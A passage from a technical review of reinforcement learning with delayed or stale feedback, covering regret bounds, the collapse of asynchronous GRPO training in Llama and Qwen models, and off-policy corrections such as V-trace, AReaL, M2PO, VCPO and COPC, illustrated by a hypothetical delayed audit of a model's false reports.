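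They also varied the delay. With a delay of 10,000 steps, or four batches, learning was about as good as with none. Performance dropped sharply somewhere between 25,000 and 50,000 steps, and beyond that point the choice of correction mattered much more. In one running task, HalfCheetah, the average reward is weak evidence about the effect of delay. Even the shortest delay seemed to hurt, but without delay three of the five runs had settled at a mediocre reward of about 1,500 and two had found a much better solution.

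Lost time is unlikely to explain the sharp drop, because a delay of 50,000 steps postpones the first update by 1% of the run, and new batches then arrive as fast as they would without delay. A discount on elapsed time would not explain the gap between the corrected versions either, because both received the same data equally late. The loss in performance depended on how the program handled the difference between the old policy and the current one.

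However, the experiment does not fully separate delay from policy staleness. The policy kept training during every wait, so a longer delay always meant a larger lag. Separating the two would require freezing the policy during some of the waits, which none of these runs did. Five runs per task is also few for results this noisy, and the researchers call for a much more thorough empirical study.

### When the costs stay the same

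The robots' tasks were easier than the theory's in one respect, because no adversary changed the rewards during the run. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay multiplies the regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones, where outcomes vary randomly around fixed averages. For $T$ rounds with a delay of $\tau$ rounds each, *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives regret of order $\sqrt{\tau T}$ in the adversarial case and $\sqrt{T} + \tau$ in the stochastic case. With a million rounds and a delay of 100, the first is 10,000 and the second is 1,100.

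The adversarial figure is higher because the costs can change just as the learner finds out about them. Suppose the auditors changed their definition of a false report every 30 days, and verdicts still took 30 days. Each verdict would then apply a definition that had just expired. One general remedy is to run $\tau + 1$ copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before it acts again. If one learner's regret over $n$ rounds is $\sqrt{n}$, the copies together have a regret of

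$$(\tau+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{\tau+1}} = \sqrt{(\tau+1)\,T}.$$

For a delay of 30 rounds, that is 5.6 times the regret without delay. Joulani and colleagues extended this scheme to delays of varying length by adding a new copy whenever all the existing ones are still waiting for feedback. The regret then depends on the largest number of rounds whose feedback is outstanding at once.

If the definition of a false report stays the same, the 15,000 false reports are an additive penalty that the model incurs only once, however long it stays in service. In *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023) prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. In their bounds, delay adds a penalty proportional to the expected delay, and apart from logarithmic factors, this penalty does not grow with the number of episodes.

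Unlike PPO, their learners count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and plan with the resulting estimates. Where an action leads doesn't depend on the policy that chose it, so counts from an old policy are as good as counts from the current one. Delay therefore hurts the learner only by making it act on temporarily incomplete counts, and the missing data matter less as the counts grow.

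Lazy updating, one of the two methods in the paper, keeps the learner's policy fixed until the count for some action has grown by a set proportion, such as doubling. The number of policy changes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. At each change, roughly $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ episodes are still outstanding, where $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is the expected delay, and each can add at most $H$ to the regret. Multiplying the number of changes by the regret that each can add gives a penalty of the order of $H^2SA\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. Because of the factor $SA$, this penalty is larger than the adversarial delay term when the environment is large and the run is short, but the adversarial term becomes larger as the run gets longer.

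Howson and colleagues tested the prediction on a chain of up to 30 states, with a reward only at the far end. They tried one constant and three random kinds of delay, with averages of up to 500 episodes. In the longest chain, the extra regret at the end of the run rose linearly with the average delay. The other method, which updates the policy as soon as any feedback arrives, performed best, though lazy updating came close when its threshold was low.

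The robots' rewards also followed fixed rules, so a learner whose data never went stale might have suffered only a modest, one-time loss. PPO cannot reuse old data as such a learner could, which helps explain the robots' losses. Its advantages measure how well an action turned out when the old policy chose the actions that followed.

### Results since 2023

A learner cannot count its visits to each state when an environment has too many states to visit. Kuang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the additive result to environments where rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Their learner repeatedly draws a random estimate of the actions' values that fits the data so far, and acts on it. Delay adds a penalty of order $d^2H^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, which again does not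 depend on the number of episodes. Neural networks do not meet the linear assumption, so the result gives no guarantee for a language model.

Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) lower the bound for adversarial costs to the order of $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$ in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*. This is the first bound with the best possible dependence on the number of states $S$, actions $A$ and episodes $K$ and the total delay $D$ together, and only the powers of $H$ are still too high. They also prove a bound with a $\sqrt{D}$ term for environments described by linear features. The corresponding result from 2023 had a larger $D^{3/4}$ term and required a simulator the learner could query at will.

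Kulkarni and colleagues add delay on purpose. To evaluate the policy from episode $k$, a learner needs to know how often that policy reaches each state. Earlier trajectories do not provide an independent check, because they came from different policies and the learner had already used them to compute the policy for episode $k$. Holding the policy fixed to collect fresh data slows learning. They instead let the policy keep changing and evaluate the old version with trajectories from later episodes. They keep each later trajectory with a probability proportional to the ratio between the old policy's probability of taking those actions and the later policy's. The trajectories that remain are distributed as if the old policy had produced them.

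The learner then finishes evaluating a policy only many episodes after using it, and treats the result as late feedback. This self-imposed delay does not raise the order of the regret as long as each update changes the policy only slightly. But if the old policy reaches a state once in 1,000 episodes, estimating that frequency takes about 1,000 later episodes, and by then the new policy may differ too much from the old one for the method to work. The algorithm therefore does not estimate visit frequencies for such rare states, and adds an exploration bonus to cover the error.

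## Llama models trained on old samples: lag, learning rate and collapse

In the robot experiments, the researchers held data back on purpose, but language-model training runs on old data because waiting for new data slows training. If a program alternates between generating responses and learning from them, generation takes most of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, for long responses, over 90% of each training step. Responses also vary greatly in length, so many processors finish early and sit idle until the longest response is complete. Asynchronous programs avoid this idle time, but the weights change while responses are still incomplete or waiting to be used.

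### Where lag builds up

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides a response's policy lag into generation staleness, which builds up while the model is writing, and waiting staleness, which builds up afterwards. Suppose a model writes half of a response with version 10 of its weights and half with version 12, and the program uses the response to update version 15. Half the tokens are five updates old and half are three, so the average lag is 4. The average was 1 when the model finished writing, and waiting added the other 3.

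The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, and found that finished responses accumulated in a pool when generation outpaced learning. Each update added one to the lag of every response in the pool, while generation staleness stayed fairly steady. In the extreme case of a report that waits a year for its audit, almost all of the lag would come from the wait.

*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that both distributed training and frequent updates speed up learning but increase policy lag.

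In another set of runs, Li, Ling and colleagues limited the age of responses, measured in policy updates. Looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. But the researchers kept the rest of the configuration fixed, including the learning rate, so a larger lag also let the policy move further. The comparison therefore can't show whether learning slowed because of the number of updates or the distance the policy moved.

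### The same lag at different learning rates

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the lag and the learning rate. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small open models from Meta, on 7,500 mathematics problems. A response received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 problems.

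The generating processors received new weights only once every $S$ updates, where $S$ is called the synchronization interval. Within each interval, the lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to 0. Song and colleagues combined intervals of 8, 16 and 32 updates with four constant learning rates. They used GRPO with its usual clipping and a small penalty for moving away from the initial model, but no further off-policy correction. A run counted as collapsed when its average training reward dropped suddenly and severely.

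Both models gave the same results:

| Interval $S$ | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 (8.0) | 64 (4.0) | stable (1.6) | stable (0.8) |
| 16 | 32 (16) | 64 (8.0) | 160 (3.2) | stable (1.6) |
| 32 | 32 (32) | 64 (16) | 160 (6.4) | 320 (3.2) |

Each cell gives the number of updates before collapse, or "stable" if the run did not collapse. The number in parentheses is the interval times the learning rate, in millionths. Every run with a product of 1.6 millionths or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 millionths or more collapsed.

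With an interval of 16, the models collapsed at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ but not at $10^{-7}$, although the samples lagged by the same number of updates. Training at the higher rate was stable with an interval of 8, so the learning rate alone did not cause the collapse.

To check that stable runs had not simply ended too soon, Song and colleagues trained the 3B model for about 1,400 updates at an interval of 32, with four learning rates from $5\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-8}$. None of these runs collapsed, whereas the run at $10^{-7}$ had collapsed after 320 updates. Cutting the learning rate by 20%, from $10^{-7}$ to $8\times10^{-8}$, was therefore enough to keep training stable for about 1,400 updates. The product of learning rate and interval is 3.2 millionths at the higher of these two rates and 2.56 millionths at the lower, so the boundary for this model and interval lies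 between those values.

The samples in those two runs had the same lag of up to 31 updates, and they should have been about equally old in hours, since the hardware and batch size were the same. If elapsed time or the number of updates were enough to ruin training, both runs should have failed. The runs differed in how far each update moved the weights. This evidence is more direct than that from the robot experiment, which used the same learning rate at every delay.

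Song and colleagues did not report how far the policy's probabilities had moved, so the product of interval and learning rate is only a proxy for policy staleness. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, measured that movement while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. After 100 updates, three runs with an interval of 64 had 74 to 78% accuracy, and three with an interval of 96 had 10 to 28%. In the runs with an interval of 96, the KL divergence between the learner's policy and the generating processors' policy had grown to between 7 and 9 nats per token by the time those processors received new weights. At that divergence, the learner typically gives a recorded token less than a thousandth of its original probability. But accuracy began to fall around update 80, so the KL figure includes the effects of the collapse and does not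 show how much movement was enough to cause it.

Pan's runs also show that the boundary depends on the model and the training setup. An interval of 64 at this learning rate gives a product of 128 millionths, 40 times the level at which the Llama models collapsed. A longer run at that interval fell from a peak of 82% to 72% after 300 updates, so 100 updates may be too few to establish stability. Even so, a designer would need to measure the boundary again for another model.

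It is also unclear whether the Llama boundary describes GRPO with or without clipping. Clipping never took effect in Pan's runs, as Pan discovered. The program, which used the open-source training library verl, compared the learner's probabilities with values the learner had recomputed at the start of each update. With only one step per batch, the two were identical, so every ratio was 1, however old the samples were. Song and colleagues also used verl with one step per batch. Their formula correctly compares the learner with the behavior policy, but if their program was configured like Pan's, their boundary applies to GRPO without clipping.

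Corrections and different objectives can change the point at which training collapses. Pan found no collapse at an interval of 96 with truncated importance weights, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 46% at every interval from 8 to 128.

### How long unstable runs lasted

The time before collapse depended on the learning rate. The four learning rates gave collapse times of 32, 64, 160 and 320 updates, and each time multiplied by its learning rate is $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Longer intervals made collapse possible at lower learning rates, but the measurements showed no effect on how soon it happened.

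Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. With an interval of 32, reducing the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ delayed collapse from 32 updates to 320. Some unstable runs of the 3B model improved on both training and test problems before losing those gains, and the slowest might have looked successful if it had been stopped after 250 updates.

The similarity between consecutive gradients gave little warning. In that slowest run it fell to about 0.05, as it did in stable runs, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

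The exact agreement among the collapse times is partly due to how Song and colleagues recorded them. They dated each collapse by the version of the weights that had produced the failed responses, and the generating processors received a new version only every $S$ updates. With an interval of 32, a collapse anywhere in the first 32 updates would have been recorded as 32. If a single constant governs all the Llama runs, the recorded times place it between $2.88\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-5}$, but they cannot show that such a constant exists.

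Most settings in the grid also had only one random seed per model. For the 3B model at an interval of 32, the researchers repeated the runs with three seeds at all eight learning rates. Runs at the four higher rates collapsed in the same batch of responses with every seed, while all runs at the four lower rates remained stable for 500 updates. The boundary at that interval is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence at the other intervals is weaker.

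In a further test, with the interval fixed at 16, Qwen3-8B collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates of the grid. At $10^{-7}$ it was stable for about 800 updates. The product of learning rate and collapse time was again constant, but its value, $6.4\times10^{-5}$, was twice that for Llama. The training problems also differed, so the model alone may not explain the doubling. The test supports the relation between learning rate and collapse time, but it adds no evidence about lag because the interval never changed.

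All of these runs used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Other tasks, including honest reporting, might have very different boundaries.

### From displacement to drift

When the learner is $k$ updates ahead of the generating processors, the distance between their weights is the sum of the updates in between:

$$\theta_t - \theta_{t-k} = \eta \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} u_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the step that the optimizer chose for update $j$, before multiplication by the learning rate $\eta$. AdamW roughly normalizes the step for each weight, so a larger gradient does not produce a proportionally larger step. If no step is larger than $U$, the displacement is at most $k\eta U$.

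Displacement matters because the program computes the gradient from the old policy's responses. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the expected gradient from those responses and $g_{\text{new}}$ the one from responses that the current policy would produce, both at the current weights. Song and colleagues prove that, as long as the probabilities and gradients change smoothly with the weights,

$$\lVert g_{\text{old}} - g_{\text{new}} \rVert \le C k \eta U,$$

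where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. The limit on this bias is zero right after a synchronization, rises with every update, and returns to zero at the next synchronization. Halving the learning rate allows twice the lag for the same limit.

The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, so it does not explain a collapse by itself. The bias might push the policy back toward its old position. Song and colleagues propose that in a collapse it instead pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved.

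GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can have this effect. Suppose a model solved a hard problem 10% of the time when it generated the responses and now solves it 30% of the time. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.30 under the old policy and 0.46 under the current one. Dividing by the smaller number makes the old update about 1.5 times as strong as a fresh one, even if importance weighting corrects everything else. The extra strength pushes the policy further in the direction it was already moving, toward solving the problem more often. If the success rate has instead risen from 70% to 90%, the old update is only about two thirds as strong as a fresh one. The effect disappears for groups of two or three responses, and clipping, when it is active, tends to oppose further movement. The overall direction of the bias therefore depends on the problems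 and the settings.

The proposed feedback loop works as follows. The bias reinforces a recent movement, which carries the policy further from the version that generated the responses, and this increases the bias. A synchronization resets the lag, but the drift can continue if the next interval's updates point the same way. In one simple version of the model, $s_n$ measures how consistently the updates in interval $n$ point in a common direction, from 0 for no consistency to 1 for complete agreement, and

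$$s_{n+1} = \frac{\gamma s_n}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2 s_n^2}}.$$

The number $\gamma$ is proportional to the average lag times the learning rate. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, each interval keeps less than 80% of the previous interval's consistency, and the drift dies out. Doubling either the average lag or the learning rate raises $\gamma$ to 1.6, and the consistency settles at about 0.78.

This model would also explain the collapse times. Once most updates point in the same direction and the optimizer limits their size, the weights move a distance roughly equal to the number of updates times the learning rate. If training fails at a fixed distance from the initial weights, halving the learning rate doubles the time before failure. The interval determines whether the drift can sustain itself, but has little effect on its speed after that.

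Song and colleagues fitted this explanation to the collapses without observing the feedback directly. They list the missing tests, including a comparison of old and fresh gradients at the same weights. Drift that persists across synchronizations cannot explain every collapse. At an interval of 32 and the highest learning rate, the weights had already failed by the first synchronization, and Pan's runs with an interval of 96 failed before it. In both cases, any feedback must have acted within a single interval.

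In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps without off-policy correction. In one condition, the processors generating samples had current weights but calculated with low-precision numbers, which gave a roughly constant mismatch. In the other, the processors kept the initial weights and used normal precision, so the mismatch grew as the learner updated. Final accuracy was 26.4% in the first condition and 0.2% in the second, compared with 46.5% for training on fresh samples and 8.2% for the untrained model. The growing mismatch was much more damaging here than the nearly constant one. This supports part of the feedback explanation, but a mismatch caused by stale weights would grow even without feedback, because the learner's weights keep changing.

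If a model learned only from audited reports sampled a year earlier while updating continuously, the Llama boundary would severely limit its learning rate. With 10,000 updates a year, the rate would have to be about $2.6\times10^{-10}$, roughly 200 times lower than the lowest rate that Song and colleagues tested. This figure is extrapolated from intervals of at most 32 updates, so it indicates the scale of the problem rather than a usable setting. A few late penalties among fresh samples would be less dangerous, because the fresh samples would supply most of the gradient and the feedback would be weaker. None of this applies if the model stays unchanged while the auditors work.

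### Delayed gradient descent

A similar trade-off between delay and learning rate has a precise solution in ordinary optimization. Suppose a program minimizes the quadratic function $f(w) = hw^2/2$, where $w$ is a single weight and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, but each gradient arrives $k$ updates late:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta h w_{t-k}.$$

With a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.2 and no delay, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches the minimum at 0. With a delay of ten updates, the first eleven gradients are all computed at the weight's starting position. Each subtracts 0.2, so the weight ends up at −1.2, further from the minimum than it started. Later gradients are also ten updates old, so the weight keeps reversing too late and its swings grow. Yang, Zhang and colleagues simulated this case with some added noise in *PipeMare* (2019), and the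 weight quickly diverged.

They and Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the same stability limit:

$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{2}{h}\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4k+2}\right).$$

With a curvature of 1, the largest stable learning rate is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one update, and about 0.15 with a delay of ten. For curvature $h$ and a long delay of $k$ updates, it is close to $\pi/\big(h(2k+1)\big)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves it. The Llama boundary shows the same inverse relation between learning rate and lag.

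The relation also holds near a minimum of a neural network's loss, where the loss is approximately quadratic. Giladi and colleagues trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, then introduced delays and continued training at different learning rates. The highest rate that kept the network at its minimum was inversely proportional to the delay. With ordinary momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, their analysis gives even lower limits on the learning rate.

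When the learning rate is low enough, the program can still find the minimum in this kind of problem despite the delay, but it needs more updates. *DREAM* (Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that a fixed delay of $k$ multiplies the number of updates needed in the worst case by about $k+1$, so a delay of ten requires about eleven times as many. It also proves that two standard momentum methods lose their usual speed advantage with a delay of even one update, and introduces a method that keeps it.

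GRPO only partly resembles delayed gradient descent. In delayed gradient descent, the function to be minimized stays fixed, and the program applies a gradient it computed at earlier weights. In GRPO, the program computes a new gradient at the current weights, but from responses that an earlier policy produced. When the policy changes, so do the responses it would produce, the importance ratios and the averages within each group. The curvature and the delay determine the limit exactly for the quadratic, but no one has derived GRPO's limit from known properties of the model, so researchers have to find it by trial.

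GRPO also has an advantage over delayed gradient descent, because the program can reweight an old response if it has stored the response's original token probabilities. A stored gradient no longer contains the information needed to do this. An audit system should therefore keep each report's text and token probabilities and compute the gradient when the verdict arrives. If it instead computed the gradient on the day of filing and applied it a year later, it would be doing delayed gradient descent and would have no probability ratio to correct for changes in the policy.

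## Reasoning and search models trained on very old samples: the off-policy corrections

An audit system that has kept each report's text and token probabilities can correct for policy staleness when the verdict arrives. Song and colleagues distinguish between limiting the lag and changing the training objective so that old samples become usable. Limiting the lag doesn't help with a late verdict unless training stops while the auditors work, so a year-old report needs a changed objective. Researchers have used such objectives to train reasoning models on samples between 64 and about 400 updates old. In the Llama runs, plain GRPO could collapse at synchronization intervals of 8 to 32 updates.

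### Why the exact correction fails for long texts

The exact correction weights each answer of $T$ tokens by the product of its token ratios:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Small changes in token probabilities can multiply into very unequal weights. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token becomes a few percent more or less likely. Their mean must then be −0.00125, because importance ratios average 1 under the behavior policy. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of $w$ has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{1000}$, or about 1.58. The median answer gets a weight of 0.29, while the 10% of answers with the largest weights account for about 62% of the total weight.

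The effective sample size measures the cost of this inequality. For a batch of $B$ answers with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $B$ if all weights are the same and 1 if a single answer has all the weight. Under the assumptions above, it is a fraction $e^{-T\sigma^2}$ of a large batch, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a token's log ratio. With 1,000 tokens the fraction is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, so 512 old answers give a gradient about as noisy as 42 fresh ones would. With 2,000 tokens it is 0.7%, equivalent to between three and four fresh answers.

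Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-1.7B on samples from a generator that kept its initial weights, and measured the effective sample size of the individual token ratios. It fell below one half after 11 updates, three updates earlier than it would have if the log ratios had been normally distributed with the same mean, because a few tokens had extreme ratios. From that update on, the importance-weighted model moved away from models trained on fresh samples.

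Many programs therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. In the 1,000-token example, the effective sample size of the token weights is still 99.75%. This introduces a bias, because a token's own ratio leaves out how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the text and how it would continue from there.

Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, add a term to token-level importance sampling that penalizes each token for how far the policy has moved, on that token and all later ones, from a fixed reference policy. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected update is then zero only at the policy that best trades reward against distance from the reference, even when the samples come from a mixture of older policies. Before training reaches that policy, the update can still differ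 from the true gradient. The practical version truncates the penalty to reduce noise, which gives up part of the guarantee. It was more accurate than GRPO in all seven matched comparisons on off-policy data, by up to 2.58 percentage points.

### What the corrections do to a late penalty

V-trace is an early method of this kind. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced it for a system in which many copies of a game-playing agent collected experience with slightly old weights. A survey, *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives its two truncated ratios:

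$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right), \qquad c_t = \min\left(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right).$$

V-trace also uses a network $V$ that estimates the future reward from each point. Let $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is how much better one step turned out than the network had estimated. The corrected estimate of the future reward is

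$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} \Big(\prod_{j=t}^{i-1} c_j\Big)\, \rho_i\, \delta_i.$$

The caps $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ are often 1. Truncation keeps extreme ratios from dominating, but the resulting value target is that of a policy between the old one and the current one. With $\bar c$ at 1, every factor in the product is at most 1, and under the assumptions of the 1,000-token example the product over the whole text is typically about one billionth. A reward at the last token then has almost no direct effect on the first token and can reach it only through many updates of the value network. This weakening resembles discounting, but it disappears if the policy has not changed, since every factor is then 1.

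In symbols, PPO's clipped objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is now the token's ordinary importance ratio. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) takes the minimum so that the result is a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. With old samples, the ratio may be outside the range before the first step.

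Token masking, unlike PPO's clip, treats ratios above and below the range alike. It multiplies the advantage by

$$\rho_t \quad \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_\ell \le \rho_t \le 1+\varepsilon_h, \qquad \text{and by } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Tokens inside the range keep their exact ratio, and the policy learns nothing directly from tokens outside it. Masks can also apply to whole answers. In one comparison in *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such a rule masked every answer, leaving nothing to train on. *Stable Asynchrony* also describes a one-sided rule in DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, which drops an answer only if it has a negative advantage and its mismatch exceeds a threshold.

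AReaL, an asynchronous training system that Fu and colleagues (2025) built for language models, separates two jobs that PPO gives to a single old policy. The behavior policy produced the sample, and a more recent proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ marks the point from which the next few steps should not stray. The objective for each token is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

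Suppose a good action had probability 0.2 under the old policy that chose it, 0.5 under the proximal policy and 0.55 now. Ordinary PPO computes a ratio of $0.55/0.2 = 2.75$ and stops reinforcing the action. AReaL applies the clip to the ratio $0.55/0.5 = 1.1$, so the action keeps its gradient, with a weight of $2.5 \times 1.1 = 2.75$. The formula must keep the factor $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, because without it the program clips movement since the latest batch and ignores the lag, as in Pan's runs. Extreme values of this factor can still make the update noisy, so some versions drop tokens where it is very large.

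Fixed ranges judge each token by itself. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, instead limit the spread of the ratios across a whole batch. Their method, M2PO, drops tokens one after another until the mean squared log ratio of the remaining $N$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\log \rho_i)^2,$$

is below a threshold, which Li, Zhou and Lan set to 0.04 in their comparison. In the 1,000-token example this mean is about 0.0025, so M2PO would drop nothing. If ten of those tokens had log ratios of 3 or −3, it would have to drop six of them. A mask with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 would drop all ten. M2PO thus keeps more of the informative tokens, though it is still biased against the ones on which the policy has changed most.

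Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, lowers the learning rate when old samples make the gradient unreliable:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta \sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}_{\text{old}}/B}{\text{ESS}_{\text{fresh}}/B}}.$$

The denominator comes from a step on fresh samples, where the share is close to 1. At an effective share of 8%, the learning rate falls to about 29% of its normal value. VCPO weights whole answers by the product ratio, truncated at 8, and uses the baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance given those weights. The truncation introduces bias. The lower learning rate doesn't change the gradient's direction, but it slows learning from every sample in the batch, including fresh ones.

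These choices matter for the audited model whose probability of a false report was 0.5 when it filed the report and has since risen to 0.9 or fallen to 0.1. The table treats a report as a single token and gives the factor by which each method multiplies the penalty on a stored false report.

| Correction | False reports have spread (ratio 1.8) | False reports have faded (ratio 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
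| Exact ratio | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| V-trace with caps at 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Token masking, range 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 | 0 |
| AReaL, at the first step on a batch | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| M2PO, if most other tokens have changed little | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| VCPO, including its lower learning rate | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Token masking discards the whole penalty once false reports have become common, which is when a designer would most want it. In a real report, the change in probability is spread across many tokens, and each may stay within the range the mask allows. But if the change is concentrated in a few decisive words, such as a claim to have run a test, the mask removes those words from the update.

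### Stable training at lags of 10 to 256 updates

Huang and colleagues found that the effective sample size fell first, then the distance between the policies jumped, and then reward dropped. The gradients in the Llama runs had given no such warning. In runs of Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with lags of up to 12 updates, truncation and masking both eventually failed, while VCPO matched training on fresh samples. With Qwen2.5-7B and a lag of up to 10, VCPO scored 71.6% on a competition mathematics test, against 72.0% with fresh samples, and used 31% fewer processor hours. It also remained stable at a lag of 128.

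The VCPO experiments allowed a lag of only two updates for long problems in which the model calls tools over several turns, because the texts are longer and tool outputs are often unlike anything in the model's training. VCPO scored 27.8% on that test, compared with 26.7% for training on fresh samples, and used 40% as many processor hours.

*Prosperity before Collapse* reports that M2PO trained six models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, stably on samples at least 256 updates old and matched the accuracy of training on fresh samples. The title refers to runs with no limit on the ratios, which improved for a while on stale data before they collapsed. The early improvement suggests that the old samples still contained useful information and that the collapse came from how the program used them.

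Researchers disagree about why training on old samples fails. Huang and colleagues blame a few answers with dominant weights. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces GRPO's collapse on old samples to drift in the later parts of answers with negative advantages, and filters those parts out. If that diagnosis holds more widely, late penalties would be riskier than late rewards. Researchers also disagree about whether to correct by token or by whole answer. Truncating the whole-answer ratio delayed collapse longest among the truncation and masking rules that Huang and colleagues tried, but Bai and colleagues got better results with token ratios.

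### Advantages that still belong to the old policy

Even a perfect weight for each token leaves the token's advantage unchanged. Suppose a model can answer a question from memory, which succeeds 50% of the time, or search first. When it produced the stored answers, it searched half the time but often misread the results, so searching succeeded only 40% of the time. It has since learned to read the results, and searching now succeeds 80% of the time, though the model still searches half the time.

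In the stored data, the average success rate is 45%, and the decision to search has an advantage of −0.05. Under the current policy, the average is 65% and the advantage is +0.15. The importance ratio of the decision to search is 1 because its probability has not changed. Correcting only for each token's ratio would therefore teach the model to search less, based on mistakes it no longer makes.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this advantage staleness. The ratio of the whole answer would correct it, but for long texts that ratio is too noisy. Their method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction, adjusts the weight and the advantage separately. For the weight, it uses token masking with a range of 0.8 to 1.28. For the advantage, it uses a value network like V-trace's and reweights the later steps:

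$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t} \bar\rho_j\, \delta_j.$$

Here $\bar\rho_j$ is the ratio of token $j$, clipped to the same range, and the discount factor is 1 throughout. If the old policy misread a search result at step $j$, and the current policy is less likely to do so, the worse-than-expected outcome counts for less in the advantage of the earlier decision to search. Each step is weighted only by its own ratio, not by a product of ratios, so a reward at the end of a long text does not shrink as it is passed back to the beginning.

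Clipping limits how much staleness this correction removes. Hu and colleagues prove that the corrected values converge to those of an intermediate policy, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\,\bar\rho$. If reading the search results is a single step in the example, success has a ratio of 2, clipped to 1.28, and failure has a ratio of one third, raised to 0.8. The estimated success rate after a search rises from 40% to only about 52%, and the advantage of searching becomes about +0.01. This is enough to stop the program from discouraging searches, but far below the correct +0.15. V-trace with caps at 1 would reach 67% in this case, because there is no long product of ratios to shrink the correction. If the improvement were spread over many tokens whose ratios stayed inside the clipping range, the correction in COPC could be complete.

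The two corrections also affect each other. Let $\Delta$ be the error in a token's weight and $e$ the error in its advantage. The product of the two estimates then differs from the correct product by

$$(\rho + \Delta)(A + e) - \rho A = \Delta A + \rho e + \Delta e.$$

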